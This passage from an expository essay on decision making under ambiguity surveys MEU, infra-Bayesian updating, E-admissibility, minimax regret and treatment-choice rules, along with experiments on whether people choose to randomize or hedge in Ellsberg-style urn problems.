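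Siniscalchi points out that the cost affects the bet only by determining which plan was best. Hanany and Klibanoff set out to allow later choices that depend on the plan in this way. Even if S were zero, the agent would bet on different colours depending on whether it bought the extra prize.

He has a different objection, which seems more serious. Suppose an urn of 90 balls has 30 black ones and at most 30 red ones, and the rest are yellow. The agent learns that the ball is not yellow and bets on black or red. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the best plan was to bet on black, and the agent keeps all its priors. If a yellow ball would have paid 1, a plan to bet on red was among the best, and an agent with that plan must discard every prior except the one with 30 balls of each colour. So the agent has the same information in both cases but regards the urn as ambiguous in only one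 of them, because of a prize that it can no longer win. (Red ties with black at the start here, but Siniscalchi notes that allowing slightly more than 30 red balls breaks the tie and still leaves the agent with almost no ambiguity.)

This conflicts with Ellsberg's account, in which ambiguity depends on the quality of one's information. Siniscalchi adds that the problem doesn't arise for agents whose choices always fit definite probabilities, even if they violate expected utility in other ways. Such agents can take account of branches that are no longer reachable without changing their view of which events are likelier.

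### Keeping a score for the branches that did not happen

A more recent proposal, from infra-Bayesianism, keeps the priors unchanged and records what the branches the agent can no longer reach would have been worth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing this theory of learning and choice on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020, to account for agents too small to hold an exact model of the world among their hypotheses. Like MEU, the theory evaluates options by their worst expected value over a set, but each member of the set is a pair made up of a measure and a constant. The measure is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and the agent adds the constant to the expected utility.

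When the agent learns something, it cuts each measure down to what can still happen. It then adds to the constant whatever expected utility that measure gave to the branches that are now closed, assuming that the agent would have followed its plan there. For the coin plan after heads, the closed branch is the bet on black after tails. If p is the chance of red, that branch contributes ½ · (1 − p). An option that wins with probability w(p) after heads therefore has the value

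min over p of [½ · w(p) + ½ · (1 − p)].

For the bet on red, w(p) is p and the value is 0.5, while the ticket's value is 0.445. Kosoy and Appel then shift and rescale these values so that a sure loss counts as 0 and a sure win as 1. After rescaling, the bet on red has a value of 0.6, a fresh toss 0.5, the ticket 0.49 and a bet on black 0.4. The agent now ranks the bet on red first, whereas ordinary updating would have ranked it last or tied for last.

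| How the agent updates | Coin plan before the toss | Bet on red after heads | Ticket after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prior by Bayes' rule, original set | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Every prior by Bayes' rule, rectangular set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Only the priors that fit the plan | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Every prior, with a score for closed branches | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The bet on red can be worth as much as 0.6 because the bet on black would have done well in the urns where red does badly. The same method resolves the signal example. After L, keeping the bet on the event has an unscaled value of 0.6, compared with about 0.44 for the ticket, so the agent keeps the bet and the signal does no harm.

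Before rescaling, the coin has the same values that a resolute agent would get by comparing whole plans, so the agent still prefers to mix and must again give up consequentialism. An advantage of the infra-Bayesian version over discarding priors is that the agent never pretends to know more about the urn than it does. It can also forget the details of the tree as long as it keeps the constants. But if it loses track of how it came to hold the bet on red, it has no constant to add and would pay for the ticket like any other MEU agent.

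### Whether the agent and the theorist have the same tree

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, denies that the conflict exists in the form critics give it. He argues that dynamic consistency is about plans for contingencies, so theorists should apply it to the contingencies the agent actually expects. They usually apply it instead to a decision tree of their own.

His example is an investor in a company testing its only drug. She has good evidence that the drug has a ⅓ chance of performing regularly, and no further information about whether it will perform well or badly. Her bets on these outcomes have the structure of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, and she has the usual preferences. The standard argument supposes that the company will report only whether the performance was bad. Her choice between two bets whose payoffs differ only if it wasn't bad is then a plan for what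 to do if the company reports that it wasn't, and she must make the same choice when she receives that report.

But nobody has told her she will get this report. The company might publish the full results, say only whether the performance was good, or publish nothing. If she thinks silence is possible, her initial choice covers silence as well as the report. She could prefer one bet after the report and the other after silence, and whichever she chose at the start would agree with one of these later preferences. Hill proves that, in a family of such cases, an agent can have Ellsberg's preferences and still satisfy consequentialism and dynamic consistency on her own decision tree.

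Hill shows that if the theorist's tree does match the agent's, consistency requires her beliefs to be essentially rectangular. In that case she doesn't have Ellsberg's preferences, and the critics' argument doesn't apply to her. If she does have them, she must be using another tree. Hill similarly concludes that an agent who is consistent on her own tree turns down free information only if accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive, which means it wasn't really free.

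This argument is persuasive for the investor, who can reasonably be unsure what she will learn. It also gives a reason to use rectangular sets even if one does not find them attractive as beliefs. It remains unclear whether real people who show Ellsberg's pattern have such trees in mind, since the pattern itself is most of the evidence that they do.

Hill's argument helps less with an agent that tosses a coin on purpose. That agent knows that it will see heads or tails before it bets and will learn nothing else, so the theorist is unlikely to have misdescribed its tree. Its beliefs would then have to be rectangular with respect to the coin, which makes the coin plan worth 0.4. If the agent expected to see the ball before the coin, its original priors would already be rectangular for that order of events, which is why the slip that wins when the coin matches the ball keeps its value of 0.5.

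## What other rules for imprecise probabilities say about mixing

Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing with a set of priors besides MEU, which ranks options by their worst expected value. Under E-admissibility and maximality, the agent may mix but never has to. Under minimax regret, it often has to mix, though not always with the same probabilities as under MEU.

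### Best under at least one prior

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed *E-admissibility*. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. *Maximality*, named by the statistician Peter Walley, is more lenient. An option is maximal unless some single alternative is better under every prior. Neither rule ranks the options it permits, so the agent often has several to choose from.

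In the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, the bet on red is best if the chance of red is 0.5 or more, and the bet on black is best if it is 0.5 or less. No prior makes the 0.49 ticket best, so it is not E-admissible. The ticket is still maximal, because the bet on red is worth less than the ticket if 40 balls are red, and the bet on black is worth less if 60 are. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, it has an option worth 0.5 under every prior, so the ticket is no longer maximal.

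| Option | Priors that make it best | E-admissible | Maximal without a coin | Maximal with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | Chance of red 0.5 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bet on black | Chance of red 0.5 or less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket | None | No | Yes | No |
| Fair coin between red and black | Chance of red exactly 0.5 | Yes | Not available | Yes |

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses an almost identical example to distinguish these rules from MEU. It also restates Walley's theorem that E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options if the agent can mix freely and its set of priors is closed and convex. The theorem closely resembles Pearce's lemma, but it considers only the agent's own priors rather than all possible priors.

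The theorem requires the set of priors to be closed. Schervish and colleagues describe an act that ties for best with two others under a single prior on the edge of the set. If that prior is removed, the act is not best under any prior left in the set, but no mixture of the other two acts beats it under all the remaining priors.

Any option that an MEU agent selects is also maximal. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) orders the rules by strictness in this way, following Troffaes's 2007 survey, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. But an MEU agent without a coin can select an option that is not E-admissible, as in the ticket example.

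### Permission without preference

If a mixture is best under some prior, every act in it ties for best under that prior. Each act is therefore E-admissible on its own, and the agent may choose any of them without randomizing.

E-admissibility can permit each of two bets but rule out tossing a fair coin to choose between them. Suppose the ticket wins with probability 0.55 instead of 0.49. Red is still best if the chance of red is 0.55 or more, black is best if it is 0.45 or less, and the ticket is best in between, so all three are E-admissible. But a fair coin toss between red and black is worth 0.5, which is less than the ticket under every prior, so it is not E-admissible.

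We can apply E-admissibility to the quantilizer by treating each possible assignment of hidden costs as a prior. In the ten-action problem, the adversary has 5 units of cost. Action 8 ties for best if 2 units are on action 10 and 1 is on action 9, so it is E-admissible. Making action 7 tie would take 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units, more than the adversary has. So the E-admissible actions are 10, 9 and 8, the same three that the best quantilizer draws from. But E-admissibility also permits taking action 10 every time.

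Maximality is more lenient here too if the agent can't randomize. It permits every action from 5 to 10, because 5 units of cost on any rival would reduce its value to 5 or less. A random draw from the top three actions is worth at least 7.33 whatever the costs are, so it rules out actions 5, 6 and 7, just as the coin rules out the ticket.

As Schervish and colleagues note, Levi's full theory uses E-admissibility only as a first step, then chooses among the remaining options by other considerations, such as security. If the urn agent measures security by worst-case value, it discards the ticket in the first step and comes to prefer the toss to either bet only in the second, because the toss has a worst-case value of 0.5 and each bet has one of 0.4.

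This two-step agent is also more willing than an MEU agent to act on the coin's result. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent can still choose red, black or the ticket but can't toss again. It discards the ticket as before and is left with a tie between red and black, so it can follow the coin. But if it can no longer choose black, the ticket becomes E-admissible again and has a higher worst-case value than red, so the agent takes it.

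### Giving up an ordering or giving up independence

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has compared these rules since the 1980s. In a 1988 article, he contrasted decision theory without "independence" with decision theory without "ordering". MEU gives each option a value that doesn't depend on what else is available, but it violates the independence axiom. E-admissibility respects a form of independence, since mixing two inadmissible options never produces an admissible one, but it doesn't rank the options.

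Without a ranking, what the agent may choose depends on the menu. If the menu contains only the bet on red and the 0.49 ticket, both are E-admissible, because the ticket is better when the chance of red is below 0.49 and the bet is better when it is above. If the bet on black is also available, the agent may no longer choose the ticket, even though neither bet alone rules it out.

MEU, E-admissibility and maximality all pass one common test of coherence. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if the agent would definitely choose it over not betting, and they prove that no finite collection of favourable bets guarantees a loss under any of the three rules. If a collection did guarantee a loss, its total expected value would be negative under every prior. At least one bet in it would then have a negative expected value under some prior, so that bet could not have been favourable.

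The rules differ when choices come in sequence. An MEU agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, a result that Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits first to Seidenfeld's 2004 comparison of MEU with E-admissibility. An E-admissible agent never has to do this, because it could use the same prior from its set for every choice, as an expected-utility maximizer would. But it may also use one prior now and another later.

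### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues against that freedom in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010). He imagines someone who will be offered two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. She knows beforehand that she will get both offers, her opinion about H won't change between them, and she cares only about money.

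Taking both bets earns $5 for certain, so Elga holds that no perfectly rational person would reject both. For someone who gives H a single probability h, bet A is worth 15 − 25h and bet B is worth 25h − 10. At least one of these is always positive, so she accepts at least one bet. But if her probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, permissive rules such as E-admissibility let her reject A because H might have probability 0.8, and then reject B because H might have probability 0.1. Levi accepted this, since he saw no obligation to use the same distribution in separate decisions.

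The problem arises only because the bets come one at a time. If she could choose among A, B, both and neither at once, no prior would make "neither" best, so E-admissibility would rule it out.

Elga considers several ways to repair the permissive rules. An agent could value every bet using the midpoint of her range of probabilities, but then she would have exact betting odds despite her vague evidence, which imprecise probabilities were supposed to avoid. She could narrow her range each time she acts, but then putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain. Or she could form a plan when she rejects bet A, and accept bet B because of that plan. Elga objects that bet B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered bet A, so her earlier refusal can't make it irrational to reject bet B now. The same objection applies to a resolute agent that refuses the ticket.

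Chandler replied that the argument doesn't cover every rule for imprecise probabilities, because an MEU agent who looks ahead takes both bets. If she has accepted A, she expects to accept B too, since the two bets together give her a certain $5, while A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. If she has rejected A, she expects to reject B and end up with nothing, since B alone has a worst expected value of −$7.50. She therefore accepts A, which leads to the certain $5. The proof requires her to be certain that she will choose rationally later and remember her first choice.

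Elga conceded the point in his errata, crediting Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Chandler also showed that E-admissibility and maximality still allow her to reject both bets under the same conditions. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend imprecise probabilities more broadly, arguing that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

The MEU agent passes this test for the same reason that it prefers to toss the coin. Bets A and B offset each other, as bets on red and black do, and MEU fully counts the offset. An E-admissible agent can pass by using one prior for both decisions, but the rule alone gives it no reason to do so. Similarly, after tossing the coin, an E-admissible agent may keep its bet on red or pay a trader 0.05 to exchange it for the ticket, so it can avoid the money pump but might not.

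### Minimax regret

An option's *regret* in a state is how far it falls short of the best option available in that state. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Like MEU, it protects against the worst case, but it compares each option with the best the agent could have done in each state.

In the urn problem, betting on red has a regret of 0.2 if only 40 balls are red, as does betting on black if 60 are. The largest regret is 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11 for the ticket and 0.1 for the fair toss, so the agent tosses the coin.

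Minimizing the largest regret can lead to different mixing probabilities than MEU. If the black prize has a utility of 0.8, betting on red has a regret of 0.08 when 40 balls are red, and betting on black has a regret of 0.28 when 60 are red. An agent that minimizes its largest regret therefore bets on red with probability 7/9, while an MEU agent does so with probability 4/9.

Because regret depends on the best available option, adding an option can reverse a choice between two others. Suppose the agent has no coin and must choose between red and the ticket, with the original prizes. Red's largest regret is 0.09 and the ticket's is 0.11, so the agent bets on red. If the agent can also bet on black, red's largest regret rises to 0.2, and the agent takes the ticket instead.

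This affects whether the agent follows a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the plan requires the agent to keep its bet on red. It does so if it can only keep the bet or exchange it for the ticket, but if it could also switch to black, it would take the ticket. This is hard to defend as a principle of rational commitment, because whether the agent carries out its plan depends on an option it won't use.

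### Treating part of a population

Economists have used minimax regret mainly to study how a planner should assign a treatment whose effect is uncertain. Suppose the planner knows only that the treatment's average effect on welfare is between −0.2 and 0.3. She can treat any share a of a large population.

If the effect is 0.3, her regret is 0.3 · (1 − a), from the people she left untreated. If it is −0.2, her regret is 0.2 · a, from the people she treated. Raising a lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of them is smallest when they are equal:

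0.3 · (1 − a) = 0.2 · a, which gives a = 0.6.

| Share treated | Lowest average change in welfare | Regret if the effect is −0.2 | Regret if the effect is 0.3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Everybody | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

More generally, if the effect lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the planner treats a share U/(U − L). If the effect can't be negative, she treats everyone, and if it can't be positive, she treats no one.

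A maxmin planner treats nobody, because treating anyone lowers the worst case. Mixing doesn't help her, because leaving people untreated has the same value in every state, like the ticket. She would still treat nobody if the effect lay between −0.01 and 10, whereas a planner using minimax regret would treat 99.9% of the population. An expected-utility maximizer would treat everyone if the average effect under her single prior were positive, and no one if it were negative.

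In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski (2009) calls this kind of policy "diversification" because the planner gives different treatments to people who look identical to her. He shows that minimax regret also leads to a split in a large class of problems where welfare is not proportional to the share treated. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (2025), he connects the approach to the limits of evidence, arguing that credible research on the populations that matter for policy often gives only a range of possible effects.

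Splitting a population avoids most of the difficulty of sticking to the coin's result. A planner who treats everyone if a biased coin lands heads, with probability 0.6, has the same expected regret as one who treats 60% of people. But once the coin has landed, the first planner is treating either everyone or no one, with a largest regret of 0.2 or 0.3 respectively, and may want to change her mind. The second planner's treated and untreated groups exist at the same time and continue to offset each other, so she doesn't need a way to bind herself to her choice.

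She has to keep judging the population as a whole. If she looked at the untreated 40% in isolation, she would have to treat 60% of them under minimax regret, and then 60% of those who remained. The calculation also assumes that treating one person doesn't affect others. Many decisions can't be split at all. The urn agent has only one bet to make, and an AI system that takes a single irreversible action can't divide it among several options.

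When groups arrive one after another, the planner can also learn from the split. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and distinguishes it from conventional randomized experimentation. The minimax-regret planner chooses the shares for the people she is treating now, and the evidence is an additional benefit.

The obvious objection to assigning treatments at random is that similar people should receive the same treatment. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses a possible social preference for equal treatment. The objection is strong when the treatment matters a great deal to the people concerned. Random assignment gives everyone the same chance beforehand, but only some people end up with the better treatment.

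### The rule that randomizes least

In practice, the planner also has to allow for sampling error. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, January 2026 manuscript for the *Review of Economic Studies*) analyses a policy maker who has noisy estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. The effect in her own country may differ from that in the most similar one by up to a known amount. Even unlimited data from abroad might therefore not tell her whether the policy would help at home.

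They find that the usual criteria give her little guidance. No rule for turning the estimates into a decision is better than another in every possible case, so she can't eliminate any rule on that ground. If she follows maxmin, she can ignore the data and keep the status quo. Minimax regret uses the data but may not single out one rule.

The result depends on how the possible difference between countries compares in size with the standard error of the estimate from the most similar country. If the possible difference is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy for everyone if a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If it is larger, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and Montiel Olea and colleagues show that none of them is an all-or-nothing rule of this kind.

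They compare two of these rules. Under the smooth rule, from earlier work by Stoye and by Kohei Yata, the share treated follows a normal curve and never reaches 0% or 100%. Under their new linear rule, the share rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays there. Suppose, for example, that the two countries' effects can differ by up to 0.25 and the standard error is negligible.

| Estimated effect abroad | Possible effect at home | Share treated, linear rule | Share treated, smooth rule |
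|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.30 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 100% | 93% |

The top row shows the earlier treatment problem. In the bottom row, the treatment is certain to help, yet the smooth rule leaves 7% of people without it. Both rules have the same largest regret, 0.125, which occurs when the effect abroad is zero. Minimax regret compares rules only by their largest regret, so the smooth rule's unnecessary losses at other values of that effect do not affect the comparison.

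Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the linear rule splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates among minimax-regret rules that use the same weighted sum, treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically, and change fastest near zero. They recommend it because policy makers may find splitting inconvenient or unfair. A stronger reason, judging from the table, is that the linear rule stops splitting once the data have settled the question. Montiel Olea and colleagues also show that, for a wide range of parameter values, it has a lower worst-case regret than the smooth rule when the effect abroad is fixed and the effect at home varies.

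Whether the planner should split can also depend on how she averages regret over possible samples. According to a summary of existing results in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), when enough data would reveal the better treatment, minimizing the largest mean regret leads to an all-or-nothing rule, but minimizing the largest mean squared regret leads to a fractional one.

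Minimax regret can give no basis for choosing between treatment rules if the planner cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of their average. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2023, revised January 2026), Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov study outcomes between 0 and 1. If the sample has fixed numbers of treated and untreated people, or if treatment was assigned at random, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, so treating everyone, treating no one and splitting the population are equally good by this criterion.

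An example with the median shows why. Suppose each treatment has an outcome of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The better treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time and the worse one 40%. Always using the better one gives a median outcome of 1. If a rule picks the worse one even 5% of the time, the overall success rate falls to about 49.6% and the median drops to 0, for a regret of 1. A larger sample makes mistakes rarer, but they still lower the median to 0 in the worst case, where the better treatment's success rate is even closer to 50%.

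The criterion gives an answer in some cases where the planner knows q, the relevant quantile without treatment, and has data only on the new treatment. Never treating has a largest regret of 1 − q, because the treatment might have raised the quantile to 1, while always treating has a largest regret of q, because it might lower the quantile to 0. The planner should therefore never treat if q is above ½, and can always treat if it is below ½. Guggenberger and colleagues show that any rule that ever treats anyone can have a regret as high as q, so splitting the population cannot have a smaller largest regret than always treating. The case for treating 60% of the population thus depends on caring about average outcomes, where a small chance of the worse treatment does only a small amount of harm.

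## What people choose when they are offered a coin

Experiments can show whether people who understand a problem like the urn problem still choose as a worst-case rule would, and whether they want the coin once they know what it does. They can't show whether an agent should rank options by their worst case. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, take their standard from Ellsberg's dissertation, where a choice has normative appeal for someone if she still makes it after thorough reflection. A rule could meet this standard and still be mistaken, since people can get a problem wrong even after thinking hard about it.

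### A coin that someone else tosses

Kuzmics and colleagues gave 364 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara almost the same choice as between the 0.49 ticket and the toss. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in proportions the students did not know. Every student could bet on white, which corresponds to the ticket, or on green or yellow. Each made only one bet, because several bets might have hedged one another, and won $10 if it succeeded.

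The experimenters gave 202 of the students a fourth option. A student acting as monitor would toss a coin after drawing the balls, and the experimenters would then place a bet on green if it landed heads or yellow if it landed tails. This is Raiffa's coin flip, except that students who chose it could not switch to white after seeing the coin. An MEU agent can choose white when the coin option is missing but never when it is available.

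Before betting, some students watched short videos. One goes through the columns of Raiffa's table and shows that the coin gives an even chance of winning whether the ball is green or yellow. The other goes through the rows and shows that the chance of winning is unknown after heads and after tails. Both end with a reminder that white wins 49% of the time, and neither recommends a bet. Students without the coin option first saw a video suggesting that they could imagine a coin toss and bet according to the result.

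| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option available | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) | 26% |
| Columns only | 27% (12 of 44) | 29% (14 of 48) | 67% |
| Rows only | Not run | 41% (18 of 44) | 41% |
| Both | 58% (35 of 60) | 23% (13 of 56) | 55% |

With the coin available, watching both videos clearly changed what students chose (p = 0.007; a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the videos had no effect). The fall in bets on white, from 37% to 23%, is borderline significant on its own (p = 0.057). The evidence for a rise among students without the coin, from 45% to 58%, is weaker (p = 0.142), and with groups of this size the true change could plausibly be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 30 points. Among students who watched the videos, the difference between 58% without the coin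 and 23% with it is highly significant, but Kuzmics and colleagues say they thought of that test only after seeing the data. Without the videos, the coin option made no significant difference to the share betting on white (p = 0.402).

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many students must have misunderstood the problem even after a complete description of it, since the videos contain no new information about payoffs. They also conclude that the videos moved choices toward those that models of ambiguity aversion allow, whether or not expected utility allows them too. They estimate that at least 23% of the students made choices that fit none of these models, that up to 35% were ambiguity averse, and that expected utility can explain the rest. They get the 35% by subtracting 23% from 58%, which relies on the assumption that the students with and without the coin were otherwise alike.

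The first conclusion seems secure and the second much less so. An expected-utility maximizer may also use the coin to break a tie between green and yellow, so the coin's popularity doesn't show that anyone was ambiguity averse. Only bets on white by students without the coin option can distinguish ambiguity aversion from expected utility, and the videos had their weakest effect on those bets. Of the students without the coin option, 17% also said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those with it.

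The video about the columns probably persuaded students without the real coin to bet on the unknown box, but not to randomize by tossing a coin in their heads, as suggested. After the video, only 27% of them bet on white. Of the other 32, 24 bet on green and 8 on yellow. If all 32 had followed a fair mental coin, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Students who had seen no video divided between green and yellow in the same proportion.

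After also watching the video about the rows, most students in this group bet on white. A sophisticated agent that can't commit to following the coin does the same. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that people who had thought the problem through would want a way to commit to a randomized choice. Their experiment didn't measure how much anyone would pay for such a commitment.

### A payment rule that works as a coin

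Experimenters often ask each subject for several choices and pay for one of them, picked at random. A subject who maximizes expected utility then has a reason to answer each question as if it were the only one. For an ambiguity-averse subject, the random selection can act as Raiffa's coin. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested whether it does in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*.

In one experiment, 434 subjects chose between two bags. One held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who preferred the known bag accepted a slightly smaller prize. In the control group, subjects picked a colour and then a bag, and that one choice determined their pay. In the other four groups, they chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and one of those two choices was picked at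 random to determine their pay.

If a subject in one of these four groups chooses the unknown bag both times, she has an even chance of winning €10.20 whichever colour is drawn, because the bet on that colour is as likely as the other to be the one that pays. Choosing the known bag both times gives her an even chance of €10. An MEU agent that considers the two choices together therefore takes the unknown bag twice, even if it would have taken the known bag in the control group.

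In the control group, 50% of subjects chose the known bag. In the other groups, between 25% and 29% chose it for both colours. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as one problem and the other half treated each choice separately. Two of the groups answered six questions instead of two, with similar results. The extra questions showed that most subjects who no longer looked strictly ambiguity averse were neutral or weakly averse, and few liked ambiguity.

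These percentages are close to what random choice would produce, since a subject choosing at random would pick the known bag half the time in a single choice, and both times in a quarter of paired choices. Baillon and colleagues reject this explanation because random choice would make the four possible pairs of answers equally common, whereas the pair with two unknown bags was by far the most common. Careless answers could also lower the count in the two-question groups, where a single one removes a subject, but they would halve it on their own only if about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects gave one. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that subjects may have followed a simple rule of thumb instead of working out the hedge.

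### Whether timing mattered

The same experiment tested whether an early coin hedges as well as a late one. In some groups, before answering anything, each subject drew a sealed envelope containing the question that would count. In others, a die picked the question after the chips had come out of the bags. An agent that works backward from the coin, as in Monet and Vergopoulos's coin-first order, should see no hedge in the envelope and choose the known bag as often as in the control group. In the two-question groups, the rates of choosing the known bag were 28.7% with the envelope and 25.3% with the die (p = 0.73). This result is consistent with the reversal of order axiom, but it surprised Baillon and colleagues, who had expected a difference.

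This result does not rule out the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, in which a coin can hedge only against an outcome that is already determined. The experimenters had filled the unknown bag before the subjects arrived, so even an early envelope came after the bag's contents were fixed. Baillon and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 215 subjects and varied when they filled the bag.

In two of its four groups, the experimenter filled the bag after the subjects had drawn their envelopes. Under those models, the envelope is then useless as a hedge, and strict ambiguity aversion should be as common as among subjects who make one choice. It was 11 percentage points less common (p = 0.093), and no comparison between two individual groups was significant. At face value, some subjects treated the envelope as a hedge even when it wasn't one under the models, although the effect was smaller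 than in the main study. Baillon and colleagues estimate that between 15% and 25% of ambiguity-averse subjects fit the models. Pandemic restrictions kept them well short of their planned 80 subjects per group, so this estimate is very rough.

The follow-up also tested whether people randomize in their heads. If subjects in the one-choice group pick a colour by tossing a mental coin, filling the bag after they choose should remove the hedge, and more of them should choose the known bag. Baillon and colleagues found no sign of such a shift. Together with the uneven bets on green and yellow in California, this suggests that few people randomize in their heads, and that Raiffa's coin matters in practice mainly when someone else supplies it.

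### Subjects who would rather not mix

Other experiments offered the mixture directly and found little demand for it. In *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (a 2009 working paper, published in revised form in 2011), Dominiak and Schnedler asked subjects in Mannheim to value tickets that paid if a ball drawn from an urn was yellow, or if it was white. A "chameleon" ticket became a yellow ticket if a coin landed heads and a white one if it landed tails. An ambiguity-averse MEU agent that values the yellow and white tickets equally should value the chameleon ticket more than either.

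Of the 88 subjects whose answers were usable, 53 valued the yellow and white tickets for the unknown urn equally, and 35 of these were ambiguity averse. Only 6 of the 35 valued the chameleon ticket more than the plain ones, while 17 valued it the same and 12 valued it less. Those 12 preferred to know their ticket's colour in advance, even though they did not mind which colour it was.

Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that these subjects disliked complexity, or disliked leaving the colour to a coin. Another of their tickets supports the complexity explanation. A ball from the unknown urn decided whether the subject received a bet on heads or a sum that the subject had already said was worth the same as that bet. The two outcomes are equally good, so the extra step should make no difference, but 37% of subjects valued this ticket less than a plain bet on heads. Those subjects also tended to value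 the chameleon ticket less than a ticket of one colour, though the association is weak (p = 0.056).

Baillon and colleagues object that Dominiak and Schnedler paid for every choice, at stakes of about 10 cents a ticket. A yellow ticket and a white one together have the same expected value whatever the urn holds, so a subject who considered all her tickets together was already hedged. Someone quick to notice hedges would therefore have valued the unknown urn's tickets as highly as the known urn's, and Dominiak and Schnedler would have classed her as neutral. This left in the ambiguity-averse group the subjects least likely to see what the chameleon ticket offered.

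Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016) avoided this problem in *Hedging and Ambiguity* by paying for a single decision. One marble was drawn from a bag of 24 blue and yellow marbles, and each subject chose a colour to bet on if a coin landed heads and a colour to bet on if it landed tails. Choosing different colours hedges the bet. About a third of subjects hedged when the draw came before the toss, fewer than would be expected if they chose at random. The order of the toss, the draw and the decision had no significant effect.

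The answer form listed blue first both times, so a subject who ticked the first box twice didn't hedge. When Oechssler and colleagues rearranged the form so that ticking the first boxes produced a hedge, 44% hedged instead of 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. Baillon and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. The experiment did not identify who was ambiguity averse, and an ambiguity-neutral subject has no reason to care whether she hedges. Even so, if half the subjects had been ambiguity-averse MEU agents, as the control group in Rotterdam might suggest, at least half should have hedged.

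The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019), adds an experiment that did measure ambiguity attitudes. According to Baillon and colleagues, about half of its subjects hedged, whether or not they were ambiguity averse. The choices people make when they are offered a hedge without an explanation are therefore weak evidence of what they would want if they understood it. In the California experiment, the share choosing the coin more than doubled after the students had seen both explanations.

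### After the signal

Even people who choose the hedge may not keep to it. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this with 157 subjects and a bag of 200 numbered cards. The 100 odd cards and the 100 even cards each included 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown number of blue cards in both sets. Subjects named a colour for an odd card and a colour for an even card. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again.

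The number works as a coin because it gives no information about how many cards are blue. A plan to bet on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, while a plan to bet on red either way wins on 66. But once a subject with the first plan learns that the card is odd, blue could have almost any chance of winning up to 67%, while red has a known chance of 33%. A dynamically consistent subject stays with blue, while an ambiguity-averse consequentialist switches to red.

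A separate test had classed 51 subjects as ambiguity averse. Of these, 22 first chose a hedge. After learning the number, 17 of the 22 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan. Those who switched abandoned their plan, as the urn agent does when it gives up the bet on red for the ticket. Ambiguity-neutral subjects who had chosen the same hedge rarely switched to red.

Across all 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism (p = 0.04). Nineteen satisfied both, which is impossible in this problem for an ambiguity-averse agent who always prefers better odds. Eighteen of these had bet on red for both odd and even cards, giving up an expected 5 cents. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these subjects took a shortcut to avoid ambiguity. If their choices don't count as evidence of consistency, 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically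 consistent. That is close to the 14.5% in an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort, who asked subjects to imagine the information.

Subjects didn't know that they would choose twice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have foreseen the switch and avoided the hedge, or resolved beforehand to stay with it. This matters because the money pump works only on agents that don't look ahead. The comparison with consequentialism also assumes that subjects considered two bags, filled by different people, equally ambiguous.

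### Distrust, compound lotteries and confusion

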